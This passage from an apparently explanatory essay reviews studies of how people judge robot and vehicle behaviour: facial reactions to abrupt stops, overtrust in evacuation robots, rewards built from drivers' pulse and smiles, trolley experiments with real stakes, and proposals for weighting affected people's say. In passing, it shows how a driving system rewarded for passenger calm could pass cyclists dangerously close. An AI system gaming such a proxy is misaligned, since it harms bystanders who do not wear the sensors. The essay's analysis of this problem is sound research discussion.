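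The participants' faces showed almost none of their discomfort. Van Elburg and colleagues used software to classify the expressions of 24 participants in the most uncomfortable condition, an abrupt stop for a pedestrian. Fifteen looked neutral throughout. Of the nine who reacted, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression. The software is relatively poor at recognising fear, but the researchers checked the videos themselves and found no visible reactions that it had missed. In an earlier simulator study they cite, none of more than 31,000 images of passengers' faces was classified as fear.

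So a contractor who watched these passengers on video would have seen mostly blank faces and a few smiles. Some people smile when they are nervous, and some of the participants may have enjoyed the ride, as many said they had. Either way, a developer who interpreted smiles as approval would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the abrupt stop.

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the comfort ratings. The results for data held back from training were:

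| What the network received | Average error (points out of 10) | Share of predictions close to the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The car's acceleration | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |

The network that received both skin conductance and the car's movements worked reasonably well, and its predictions correlated with the ratings of each of the 14 people the researchers tested it on individually. But most of that performance came from the car's movements, which predicted the ratings about as well without skin conductance. Everyone also experienced the same recorded drives, so the network could learn how people usually felt at each point on the route. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the network would work on another road.

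The car's acceleration is the same for every passenger, so it can't explain why one minds a corner more than another. Skin conductance still might, but people also sweat more when they are motion sick or concentrating hard. In another simulator study that van Elburg and colleagues cite, passengers' pupils widened and they blinked less in uncomfortable situations, but the skin-conductance results were inconclusive and depended on where the electrodes were. The physiological signals in that study picked up sudden events, such as a close approach to the car ahead, but missed discomfort that built up slowly. They might well miss the discomfort of a wheelchair user whom a robot follows too closely down a long corridor.

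### What repetition does to fear

Each of van Elburg's participants experienced the abrupt stop for the pedestrian more than once. Of the nine whose faces reacted, only one reacted as strongly the second time. About half of the others reacted less, and the rest not at all. Their comfort ratings stayed fairly consistent, so they were less surprised but still disliked the stop. Someone watching only their faces on camera would have thought they had got used to it.

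Expectation can increase sensitivity too. Before the last set of drives, the experimenters told participants, falsely, that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant then found the abrupt style more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that the drive was identical.

Bad experiences may have longer-lasting effects. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, people who have been through a flood or earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance against one. This is true even after accounting for how likely they think another disaster is, so the experience seems to do more than correct their estimate of the odds. Similarly, a cyclist who was once knocked down by a delivery robot may give lower ratings to every robot that passes her. Her ratings would contain real information, because that robot does hit people, but they would also reflect a fear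 that remains after its software is fixed.

When nothing goes wrong, people tend to relax, like the passengers in the medical evacuation study, whose safety ratings rose on their second run. They may relax much faster than the evidence justifies. Suppose a robot injures someone in one pass out of 10,000, and a pedestrian meets it twice a day for a year. The chance that it never injures her in those 730 passes is

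0.9999^730 ≈ 0.93

If the robot were ten times as dangerous, she would still have a 48% chance of getting through the year unhurt. Her calm at the end of the year is therefore weak evidence about whether she has been meeting the safer robot or the more dangerous one. It is better evidence that the robot no longer bothers her, which is useful if the developer wants to know whether people can live with it.

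### Following a bad guide through smoke

People can also accept a machine's behaviour when they ought to be alarmed. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led participants to a meeting room in an office building, guiding half of them badly. Once they were inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. All 26 participants in the main experiment then followed the robot's directions, including those who had just seen it fail.

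*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) reports that the bad guide, which a hidden researcher controlled, had led people into the wrong room and circled it twice. During the alarm, it stood lit up in the smoke and pointed towards an exit at the back of the building. The participants could have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. In further tests, experimenters told some people that the robot had broken down, but those people still followed it. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

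The researchers suggested that people under time pressure had come to see the robot as an authority figure. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered that participants may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. A terrified person might follow any guide, and a calm one might follow the robot to humour the experimenter, so both would walk to the back exit. The result shows that people will follow a bad robot, but not that too little fear is the cause.

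The same group had found much more scepticism online. In its earliest test, reported in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard had 15 male students escape from a smoke-filled virtual shopping centre. Five followed the robot every time, but four said they stopped trusting it when it passed a nearby exit. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) then reported two larger experiments in which people recruited online had to find their way out of a virtual maze. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a robot guide. In one experiment, they could earn a bonus of up to $1 a round for getting out quickly. In the other, they were told to act as they would in a real emergency, and that they would survive only if they got out in time.

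When money was at stake, 42 of the 60 people whose robot had guided them badly in the first round chose it again, although only 24 said they trusted it. Many were curious or thought it might do better this time. In the pretend emergency, 31 of 60 people with a bad first round chose the robot again, compared with 29 of 30 whose robot had guided them well. The emergency also made people warier from the start. About 70% chose the robot in the first round, compared with 85% when money was at stake, and many said they did not want to trust a machine with their life.

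Even an imaginary threat to their lives seems to have made people more discriminating, as the favourable view of fear predicts, but artificial smoke in a real building appears to have had the opposite effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If people in the building had rejected a bad guide as often as those in the online emergency did, the probability of all 13 following it would have been about 1 in 5,000. But the experiments differed in more than realism. Online, people made their choice by answering a question before the round began, with time to think about the robot's record. In the building, they opened a door onto smoke and found the robot already pointing. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) acknowledge that some of their experiments conflict with their risk-based account of trust.

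A later study, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, suggests that simulation alone does not explain the difference. It repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality, following a plan registered in advance. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot corresponded closely in the two settings. Earlier comparisons of virtual and physical emergencies had given more mixed results, according to *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms for the investigation of pedestrian responses in hostile emergencies*.

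The close match suggests that researchers may not need to fill offices with smoke, but it doesn't show that either version frightened people as a real fire would. Arias, in a doctoral thesis on virtual fire evacuations, found that realistic images are not enough to make participants treat a virtual fire as a threat. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), similarly argues that people have a fight-or-flight response only if they believe they may be in danger, and volunteers in a staged emergency know they are in an experiment. An ethics board would be right to object to a more convincing fire, because it could cause a panic.

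It is risky for a developer to treat compliance as approval, because a system that learned from whether people followed the robot would have given a perfect score to a robot that guided them badly.

### Rewarding a machine for keeping people calm

Some researchers have trained driving software directly on bodily reactions. In *Visceral Machines* (2019), Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor recorded people's pulse while they drove in a simulator. When someone is alarmed, blood vessels in the fingers narrow and the pulse there weakens. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this reaction from the view of the road, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a simulated car that was learning to drive:

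reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the task counts. The software receives an ordinary crash penalty only after a crash, but a driver's pulse changes as the wall approaches, so the predicted reaction gives the software an earlier warning. With this extra signal, the car learned faster and crashed less while learning. Fear was useful information here, partly because the frightening things in this simulator were mostly things the car could crash into.

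In later work with Dean Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor used drivers' spontaneous smiles as a reward to encourage exploration, and this also reduced collisions. There is reason for caution about using the method on passengers, because van Elburg and colleagues recorded smiles during an abrupt stop. A smile might mean that someone is enjoying the drive or that the car has just stopped alarmingly close to a pedestrian.

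A reward for calm passengers has a more serious weakness, which is that a calm passenger doesn't always mean a safe car. The car still gets the reward if it squeezes past a cyclist while the passenger is looking at her phone. The cyclist's pulse would rise, but he isn't wearing a sensor. If the car brakes hard to avoid a child, the passenger's pulse jumps, and the software penalizes the car for taking the safest action available.

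Van Elburg and colleagues found that comfort generally rose again after the car stopped, and some participants said that stopping in good time for the pedestrian increased their trust. A developer could therefore score the whole episode, including the relief after the stop. That would help with the child but not with the cyclist, because the passenger doesn't see the cyclist.

### Where fear and injury risk part company

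Fear does correlate with injury risk to some extent. Pedestrians keep farther away from faster robots, and crash tests show that faster robots do more damage. Passengers in Van Elburg's study were least comfortable when the car left the least time to avoid hitting someone. A developer has good reason to investigate a manoeuvre that many people report as frightening.

The investigation may still find little risk of injury. Workers felt less safe with a virtual truck, which could not touch them, than with a real one. Their discomfort was still real, and a developer who wants people to share a pavement or a factory floor with robots has reason to reduce it even where the robots are harmless. Crash tests would not measure the inconvenience to someone who crosses the road every morning to avoid a delivery robot.

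A lack of visible fear is harder to interpret. Van Elburg's simulator had a large red emergency stop button, and the researchers made sure that all 32 passengers knew about it. Nobody pressed it, even during drives they rated as uncomfortable, so a developer who counted only emergency stops would have missed their discomfort.

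## Do distance and real stakes change decisions about harm?

Distance alone seems to change decisions about harm very little. Making the harm real can change them a lot, though not always in the same direction. People who decide on someone else's behalf sometimes take more risk than they would for themselves and sometimes less.

Distance from a harm, whether the harm is real or hypothetical, and who would suffer it are separate factors. They are easy to confuse because a typical remote rater is far from the person in the recording, can't cause any harm by watching it, and wouldn't suffer the harm himself. A shopkeeper who sees a delivery robot heading for a stranger's foot is close to a real harm that someone else would suffer. A patient who fills in a form about the exoskeleton she will wear next month is deciding for herself about a harm that is still hypothetical.

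The contractor in the invented case is harder to classify. The pass he scores has already happened, so his score can't hurt the pedestrian in the clip. But it may help train the robot that passes her next month, so his decision can have real consequences even if he sees no sign of them on his screen.

### Do people far away think more abstractly?

The usual reason to expect distance to matter is construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, we think about an event more abstractly the more psychologically distant it is. An event can be distant because it is far away, is in the future, is unlikely, or involves someone unlike us. For example, people think about love and celebration a year before a friend's wedding, but about what to wear and how to get there the day before.

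If the theory is right, a contractor in another city will see a robot delivering lunch, while the pedestrian next to it will see a wheel approaching her shoe. Remote raters would then tend to reward robots for getting the job done and overlook how they did it. Hundreds of published experiments have tested the theory's predictions, and a 2015 meta-analysis that pooled many of them found a medium-sized effect.

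The effect almost vanished in a much larger test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that 78 laboratories ran with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants read a list of everyday activities and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house".

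In the experiment on physical distance, participants imagined doing these activities in a new flat, either just outside their own city or in a distant part of the country. For people in Gothenburg, the flat was either less than 5 km away or more than 1,200 km away, near Kiruna. On average, participants chose the abstract description for 8.4 of the 13 activities when the flat was distant and 8.3 when it was nearby. The standardised effect (d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.11. In the original experiment, with 68 students in New York, it was 0.55. A researcher would need nearly 19,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the new one.

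Imagining the activities next year instead of tomorrow had an effect of 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study of 32 people. This effect may be real, because it was somewhat larger for activities whose two descriptions sounded equally pleasant. Making the imagined event unlikely had an effect of 0.03.

Social distance had almost no effect (0.006) on how abstractly people described actions once Calderon and colleagues corrected for how nice the descriptions sounded. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, would imagine the activities being done either by Hannah, who was 26 and had a lot in common with her, or by Paul, who was 44 and had little. Before the correction, people described the dissimilar person's actions less abstractly (d = −0.27), the opposite of what was predicted. But the abstract descriptions also tended to sound nicer, as a separate group of raters confirmed, so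 participants may have been choosing kinder descriptions for people like themselves.

The experiments did make things seem distant. When the researchers asked other participants how near or far the flats felt, the difference was large (d = 1.22). A more serious limitation is that all four experiments used the same questionnaire. The researchers had tried five measures of abstract thinking and kept the only one that changed as expected when they told people directly to think abstractly. The participants were also mostly students, and none of them travelled to Kiruna.

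The theory also did badly in a broader check. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times the original size. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation below 0.10.

There is little reason to think that a contractor will overlook details merely because he works in another city. If he does overlook them, the camera angle is a more likely cause. Hiring raters from the robot's own neighbourhood might still be worthwhile, because they know which pavements are narrow, but living nearby probably won't by itself make them think more concretely.

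### Hurting someone up close

Being near the victim might affect people without involving abstract thought. In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one. Many people say they would pull the lever, but far fewer say they would push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path to save the five. One explanation is that people are more reluctant to do harm when it is "up close and personal", though pushing a man also differs from pulling a lever in other ways.

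*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physical proximity changes people's decisions about real pain. Each of the 794 participants met three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three were about to receive a painful but safe electric shock, and the participant could redirect it to the third. In one of the paper's two studies, some participants could redirect the shock from a distance and others had to do it up close. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that doing it up close meant going over to the third person, making eye contact and pressing a button on that person's shoulder. Proximity had no significant effect on what participants chose.

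Only part of the sample took part in that comparison. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), reports it with 438 participants, and a study of that size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. All of the participants also watched the shocks being given, regardless of where they stood when they decided. A contractor rating a robot from another city never sees the next pedestrian it passes, so the experiment covers only a small part of the distance between a remote rater and a pedestrian.

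Closeness may affect what people call acceptable more than what they do. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) describe their experiment, in which participants could stop five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. Some could do this by clicking a switch, others by dragging the single child's photograph into the path of the threat. People were less likely to judge dragging permissible than clicking, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they intervened.

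Preference comparisons collect judgements rather than actions. If the Ugandan result holds more widely, raters may express a dislike of certain methods that they wouldn't act on. A developer could reasonably want that dislike in the training data, but it would be a poor guide to what the raters would do at the controls.

### When the harm is real

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* followed a better-known experiment with mice. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would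 do.

In the laboratory, 84% of participants pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who read about the scenario and said they would press it. The researchers never intended to shock any mice, so nothing happened when the timer reached zero.

One weakness of the study is that the students may not have believed the shocks were real. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they answered 55% on average. Hindsight may have raised that figure, since they answered after the timer had run out without a shock. Most said they had felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results. Still, in many of these "real" decisions, the student probably only half expected the harm.

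The students also answered ten conventional trolley-style dilemmas. Their answers predicted the choice of the students who only read about the mice (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship). The answers did not significantly predict the choice of the students in the laboratory (1.35), though they did predict how much those students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable it made them. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

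Evans and Brandt (2019) showed in a commentary on the experiment that this conclusion was too strong. One relationship can be statistically significant and another nonsignificant even when the two don't differ significantly from each other. When Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly, they found no significant evidence of one (p = 0.32), though the hypothetical group had so few students that the test had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Bostyn and Roets accepted in their 2019 reply that their study could not settle the question. The criticism concerns whether hypothetical answers predict which individuals will press the button, and it does not affect the gap between 66% and 84%.

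Colman and colleagues raised a different objection, which was that their experiment with the orphanage meals had produced the opposite result. More people said they would intervene than actually did:

| Decision | Who decided | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five | Students in Ghent | 66% | 84% |
| Cost one child a meal to save five children's meals | British participants | 91% | 80% |
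| Cost one child a meal to save five children's meals | Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets replied that the experimenters had donated the meals, so the children gained overall whatever the participants chose, while a shock would leave a mouse worse off. The orphanage was also on another continent, and the meals were weeks away. Any of these differences, or the difference between mice and children, could explain the reversal. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to hypothetical ratings to predict what people would do if the harm were real, because even the direction of the correction depends on the harm.

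In the later experiment with human volunteers, participants answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks before coming to the laboratory, and this time their answers predicted their behaviour. The paper calls the relationship moderate, while Bostyn, writing for a general audience, calls it "only very modest".

Hypothetical choices seem to keep some of their predictive value for years. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026), 301 people decided which of their fellow participants would lose a real $1 bonus, with the bonuses placed on the two tracks of an imaginary trolley line. They had all made hypothetical life-and-death trolley choices four or five years earlier. Those who had always minimised deaths in the earlier choices were 13 percentage points more likely than the others to minimise lost bonuses. When there were bonuses on both tracks, so that somebody would lose out either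 way, the difference was only 7 points and might be due to chance. Losing a dollar is also much less serious than a physical injury such as a broken shin.

Based on these experiments, hypothetical ratings carry some information about how people would act. But a developer who wants to know what share of people would accept a particular manoeuvre needs to check the ratings against decisions that have real consequences.

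### When the same people get hurt twice

After participants in the human shock experiment had made their choice and watched the shocks, the researchers gave them the same choice again with the same volunteers, a step that hypothetical dilemmas usually leave out. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more equally.

According to Bostyn, knowing a person's first decision did not help predict their second, even though two-thirds of people made the same choice both times. If just under 80% of people pick the more popular option each time, about two-thirds will repeat their choice even when the two decisions are unrelated.

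Participants gave reasons other than the number of people who would be hurt. One thought the two people sitting together were better off because "they have each other". Another said fate had decided who sat where, and did not want to be responsible for the victim.

This matters for robots because they meet some people again and again. Suppose a delivery robot makes a woman with a walking frame step aside every morning, which saves several other pedestrians a few seconds each time. A contractor who sees one of these encounters might reasonably approve of it. If he saw the whole week's encounters, he might want the robot to take its turn waiting. But when he compares two short clips, he can't tell that it is always the same woman, so the reward model can't learn that he would mind.

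### Paying to spare someone pain

Many of a robot's everyday decisions trade a small harm to one person against a convenience for another. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) studied a choice more like this. They gave each participant £20 and 20 chances to spend up to £1 on weakening a painful shock to another person. Paying the full £1 prevented the shock. Participants kept whatever they didn't spend, which a random multiplier could increase to as much as £200.

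The 20 people who faced this choice for real kept £12.52 on average. They had met the other person beforehand and felt a mild sample shock, and after each decision they watched a prerecorded video of a hand reacting, which they believed was live. Another 26 people read a short description and said they would keep £1.53 on average.

In a survey of 88 people, 74% wrongly expected participants to do less harm when the shocks were real. A developer who asks raters to predict how other people would behave may therefore get a confident answer that gets the direction of the effect wrong.

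Part of the gap may come from the format. The short description asked about spending the £20 as a whole, whereas the real task divided it into 20 small decisions, and it is easier to keep a pound than to refuse outright to help someone. FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested increasingly detailed hypothetical versions. People kept more money after reading a longer description, and still more when they worked through the 20 decisions on a computer. In the most detailed version, 15 people met the other person and felt the sample shock, but the money and the later shocks were imaginary. The amount they kept did not differ significantly from the amount people kept in the real task, although with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a £3 difference.

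The researchers conclude that people given a bare description fall back on the rule against hurting others, and that detail makes other motives more vivid. If so, a developer may not need real injuries to find out how people would behave. A rater could work through a simulated delivery route one decision at a time, with a countdown to when the customer's lunch is due. His choices might be closer to those of someone running the robot than his answers to a questionnaire would be.

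Detail and real money both made the participants in this experiment more willing to let someone else suffer, so raters given more detail and real stakes would not necessarily be kinder to pedestrians. Similarly, many of a delivery company's customers might say in a survey that they would wait two more minutes so that its robots could give people more room, but then choose the faster delivery in the app.

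Whether a real stake makes someone judge harm more seriously therefore depends on what the stake is. The participants had money at stake, while the other person faced the pain. A customer waiting for lunch and a pedestrian on the robot's route both have a real stake, but their feedback would probably push a reward model in opposite directions.

### Deciding for someone else

A remote rater who compares two ways for a robot to pass someone is also choosing a level of risk for that person. If people always took more risk for others than for themselves, or always took less, a developer could predict how this would affect the robot. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others.

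That average hides differences between kinds of decision:

| Kind of decision | Number of results | When choosing for others, people took |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal, such as whether to ask someone out | 9 | more risk |
| Medical | 15 | less risk |
| Financial, choosing between gains | within 54 financial results | more risk |
| Financial, choosing between losses | within 54 financial results | less risk |

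The financial results fit the idea that people feel less when the money isn't theirs. People usually avoid risk when they could gain something and take risks to avoid a loss. Both tendencies were weaker when they chose for somebody else, so those choices were closer to an unemotional calculation.

Weaker feelings explain the other results less well. Batteux and colleagues also discuss the theory that people choose for others what society approves of. Friends encourage each other to be bold in love, while doctors and parents are supposed to be careful. Doctors may also fear being sued. In one investment experiment, people took more risk with other people's money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when the researchers held them accountable for it.

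None of these categories is an obvious match for a robot passing someone on a pavement. Care robots and exoskeletons are closest to the medical studies, which suggest that raters might be more cautious on a patient's behalf than the patient would be. A small invented example shows how this could change what an exoskeleton learns. Suppose its slow setting is worth 6 to the patient. Its fast setting is worth 8 when it goes smoothly, which is 80% of the time, and 0 when it jolts her. On average it is worth

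0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

By the Bradley–Terry formula, she would prefer the fast setting about 60% of the time. A rater who knows the same odds might worry more about jolting a patient than she does about being jolted. If he values a jolt at −4, the fast setting is worth 5.6 to him, and he would prefer it only 40% of the time. The exoskeleton would therefore learn to walk fast if it were trained on her comparisons, but slowly if it were trained on his.

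The developer couldn't tell from those comparisons whether the rater was cautious or misinformed. A rater who valued a jolt at 0, as the patient does, but thought it happened 30% of the time would also value the fast setting at 5.6. The developer could distinguish the two by showing both raters the true rate, which would change the misinformed rater's answers but not the cautious one's.

The meta-analysis is only indirect evidence about raters. Batteux and colleagues included studies in which people chose for somebody else and excluded those that asked for ratings or advice. A contractor scoring a clip is doing something closer to giving advice, and probably doesn't expect to be held responsible for the result.

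### Who was at risk?

Hardly anyone who made these decisions could get hurt. The students in the mouse experiment were safe whether or not they pressed the button, and so were the people deciding which volunteers got a shock. FeldmanHall's participants felt one mild shock at the start (they rated the pain at about 3 out of 10), but after that only the other person could be hurt. The studies of self and other did include people choosing for themselves, but more than two-thirds of the results concern money, usually small amounts.

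These experiments therefore describe the contractor's situation much better than the pedestrian's. They help predict how someone in no danger will weigh one stranger's pain against another's, or against his own convenience, but they can't show whether someone whose own ankle is in the robot's path would choose the same way. Even the volunteers who wore the electrodes were working with the researchers, so their behavior doesn't show what people would choose if they faced an unwanted shock themselves.

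## Should the people who bear the harm decide what counts as acceptable?

People who bear the harm should decide what a robot may do to their own bodies, but they have no special right to decide how to divide a risk between themselves and other people. Suppose pedestrians give the delivery robot an average rating of 2 out of 7 for passing half a metre away, remote raters give it 4, and both groups have reported their views accurately. Collecting more ratings won't show which group's standard the robot should meet, because that depends on who is entitled to set the standard.

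### A say for everyone affected

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes its appeal to a basic intuition about democracy, that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because otherwise they are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control.

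Democracies usually give a say to the citizens of a territory rather than to everyone a decision affects. The political theorists Fung and Gray point out that this leaves some people with no democratic way to protect interests that a decision profoundly affects. If a delivery robot clips a tourist's ankle, she has the same problem on a small scale. She can't vote for the council that licensed the robot, and she isn't a customer of the operator.

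It is hard to say who counts as affected by a decision, because that often depends on the outcome. Robots affect pedestrians if a council sends them along the pavement, but cyclists if it sends them down the cycle lane. The council would have to know the outcome before it could say who was entitled to take part. Goodin responded to this problem in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) by including everyone a decision might possibly affect, which would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argued that an ideal democracy would limit what people could vote on but not who could vote.

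This is consistent, but it doesn't help the robot's operator much. The contractor would get a vote too, because he might visit the city one day and meet the robot, and the principle alone doesn't give his vote less weight than the pedestrian's.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". The contractor who might visit would then have a tiny share of the power, and someone the robot could never affect would have none. They measure stakes by how much the decision affects the way a person's life goes, not by how strongly the person feels about it. A pedestrian with brittle bones would therefore get extra power, but one who dislikes robots on principle would not.

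Part of their argument is about respect. If everyone has an equal vote, people with little to lose can outvote those with a lot to lose, which hardly treats the second group's interests as equally important. They also argue from autonomy that a decision that concerns only one person should be hers alone.

Their other argument is mathematical, and the care robot that hands people mugs can illustrate it. Its slow handover was worth 6 points to everyone, while its fast one was worth 8 to the 60% of people it didn't hurt and 2 to the rest. In an equal vote among 100 recipients, the fast handover would win by 60 to 40. If each vote were weighted by the difference the choice made to that person, the 60 people who gained 2 points each would have a total weight of 120 and the 40 who lost 4 points each would have 160, so the slow handover, which is better on average, would win.

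Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this. If I(x) is how well option x serves a person's interests, that person's vote between x and y gets the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

As long as people vote in their own interests, the winner is the option with the higher total of f(I). In the mug example, f leaves the numbers unchanged. A developer could instead choose a function that gives priority to people who are badly off, such as the square root. Falling from 4 to 1 would then count as a loss of 1, and falling from 9 to 6 as a loss of 0.55, although both people lose 3 points.

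The weights apply to one pair of options at a time. A pedestrian may have a lot at stake in whether a robot passes her at half a metre or one metre, but almost nothing in whether it passes at one metre or stops.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting would be needed even if a developer could measure stakes this precisely, because we can know how much a decision matters to somebody without knowing which option she prefers. For example, a physiotherapist can tell that an exoskeleton's speed matters a great deal to a patient recovering from a stroke, but still has to ask her whether she wants it faster or slower.

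Deciding who should measure the stakes is harder. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that measuring them requires a theory of justice, including an account of what people's interests are and how to compare them. But a customer who wants his lunch and a pedestrian who wants more room disagree mainly about how to compare their interests, so they would probably disagree about the weights too.

Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses an alternative from Goodin and Tanasoca, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it between decisions as they like, so nobody has to measure anyone else's stakes. A wheelchair user could use most of her votes to keep robots away from dropped kerbs. But strength of feeling would again influence the outcome, and someone badly affected by many decisions would have to divide the same total among more of them.

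Some of the people with the most at stake, such as small children, can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give a child's share of the power to whoever is most likely to represent her interests well, even if that isn't her parents. They would not give experts extra votes. An engineer with crash-test results may persuade pedestrians that a manoeuvre is safer than it looks, but his knowledge shouldn't let him outvote them.

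### The impartial spectator

There is also a case for excluding people with a stake, for the same reason that a football club doesn't supply the referee for its own matches. The eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith proposed that we judge our conduct as an impartial spectator would, someone who understands everyone's feelings but has no stake in the outcome.

The philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance* is a later way to get impartial judgements. People choose the principles for a society without knowing what position they will occupy in it, so they can't favour themselves. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* discusses a proposal to choose principles for AI in this way. For the delivery robot, people would agree on a passing distance without knowing whether they would be the customer waiting for lunch or a pedestrian walking home with a bad hip.

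A remote rater may resemble Adam Smith's impartial spectator because the robot can't hit him, but Smith's spectator also understands what the people involved feel. A contractor watching a video often can't tell how hard a robot pressed or whether it frightened anyone. The contractor also differs from someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who has to take every position seriously because she could end up in any of them. Knowing that he will be neither the customer nor the pedestrian makes it easy for him to treat both fairly, but also to give them little thought.

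### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Driverless cars test both ideas, because a crash can force a choice between the people inside a car and the people in front of it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked US residents about such choices in six online surveys. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

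The researchers then asked what people would buy. Participants who imagined riding with a family member still tended to consider the sacrifice moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect them. Other participants divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. Programming that would kill the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for how comfortable participants were with other people having such cars, but 33 for whether they would buy one themselves.

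Bonnefon and colleagues call this a *social dilemma*. Everyone might be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each person has a reason to ride in one that prioritises protecting its passengers. The all-affected principle doesn't resolve this, because the same person gives one answer as a citizen and another as a buyer.

A government could require every car to minimise deaths, but participants didn't want that either. Their average support for legal enforcement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the regulation could therefore increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. In an invented example, if driverless cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year and the regulation prevented 10 more, a one-year delay would cancel about a century of the regulation's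 benefits.

Participants in these surveys each earned 25 cents, and none of them bought a car or risked anything. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that they measured opinion at the start of a public debate. The surveys are better evidence that people apply different standards to themselves and others than they are of how many people would refuse to ride in a regulated car today.

### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

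Later experiments asked people to imagine themselves in different positions. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, showed participants a car that had to kill either one passenger or one pedestrian. The results of their first study, with 609 people in the analysis, were:

| Imagined position | Share who chose to sacrifice the pedestrian |
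|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 22.8% |
| Observer | 30.7% |
| Passenger | 32.4% |

People favoured their own side, but not by much. Even among those who imagined being the passenger, about two-thirds chose to sacrifice the passenger.

The time people had to decide affected their answers more than their perspective did. Of those who had about five seconds, 21.5% chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those who had 30 seconds. Christiano and colleagues' contractors also took only a few seconds over each comparison, so haste might affect such answers more than perspective does. However, Frank and colleagues excluded people who answered too slowly in the first group or too quickly in the second, which removed about a quarter of the sample and may have made the two groups less comparable.

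Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, varied the number of lives at stake in four experiments with 1,390 people in total. In every experiment, people who imagined being pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice passengers, and those who imagined being passengers were the least willing. This gap shrank as more lives were at stake in the two experiments that recruited largely on a university campus, but hardly changed in the two with older participants from an online panel.

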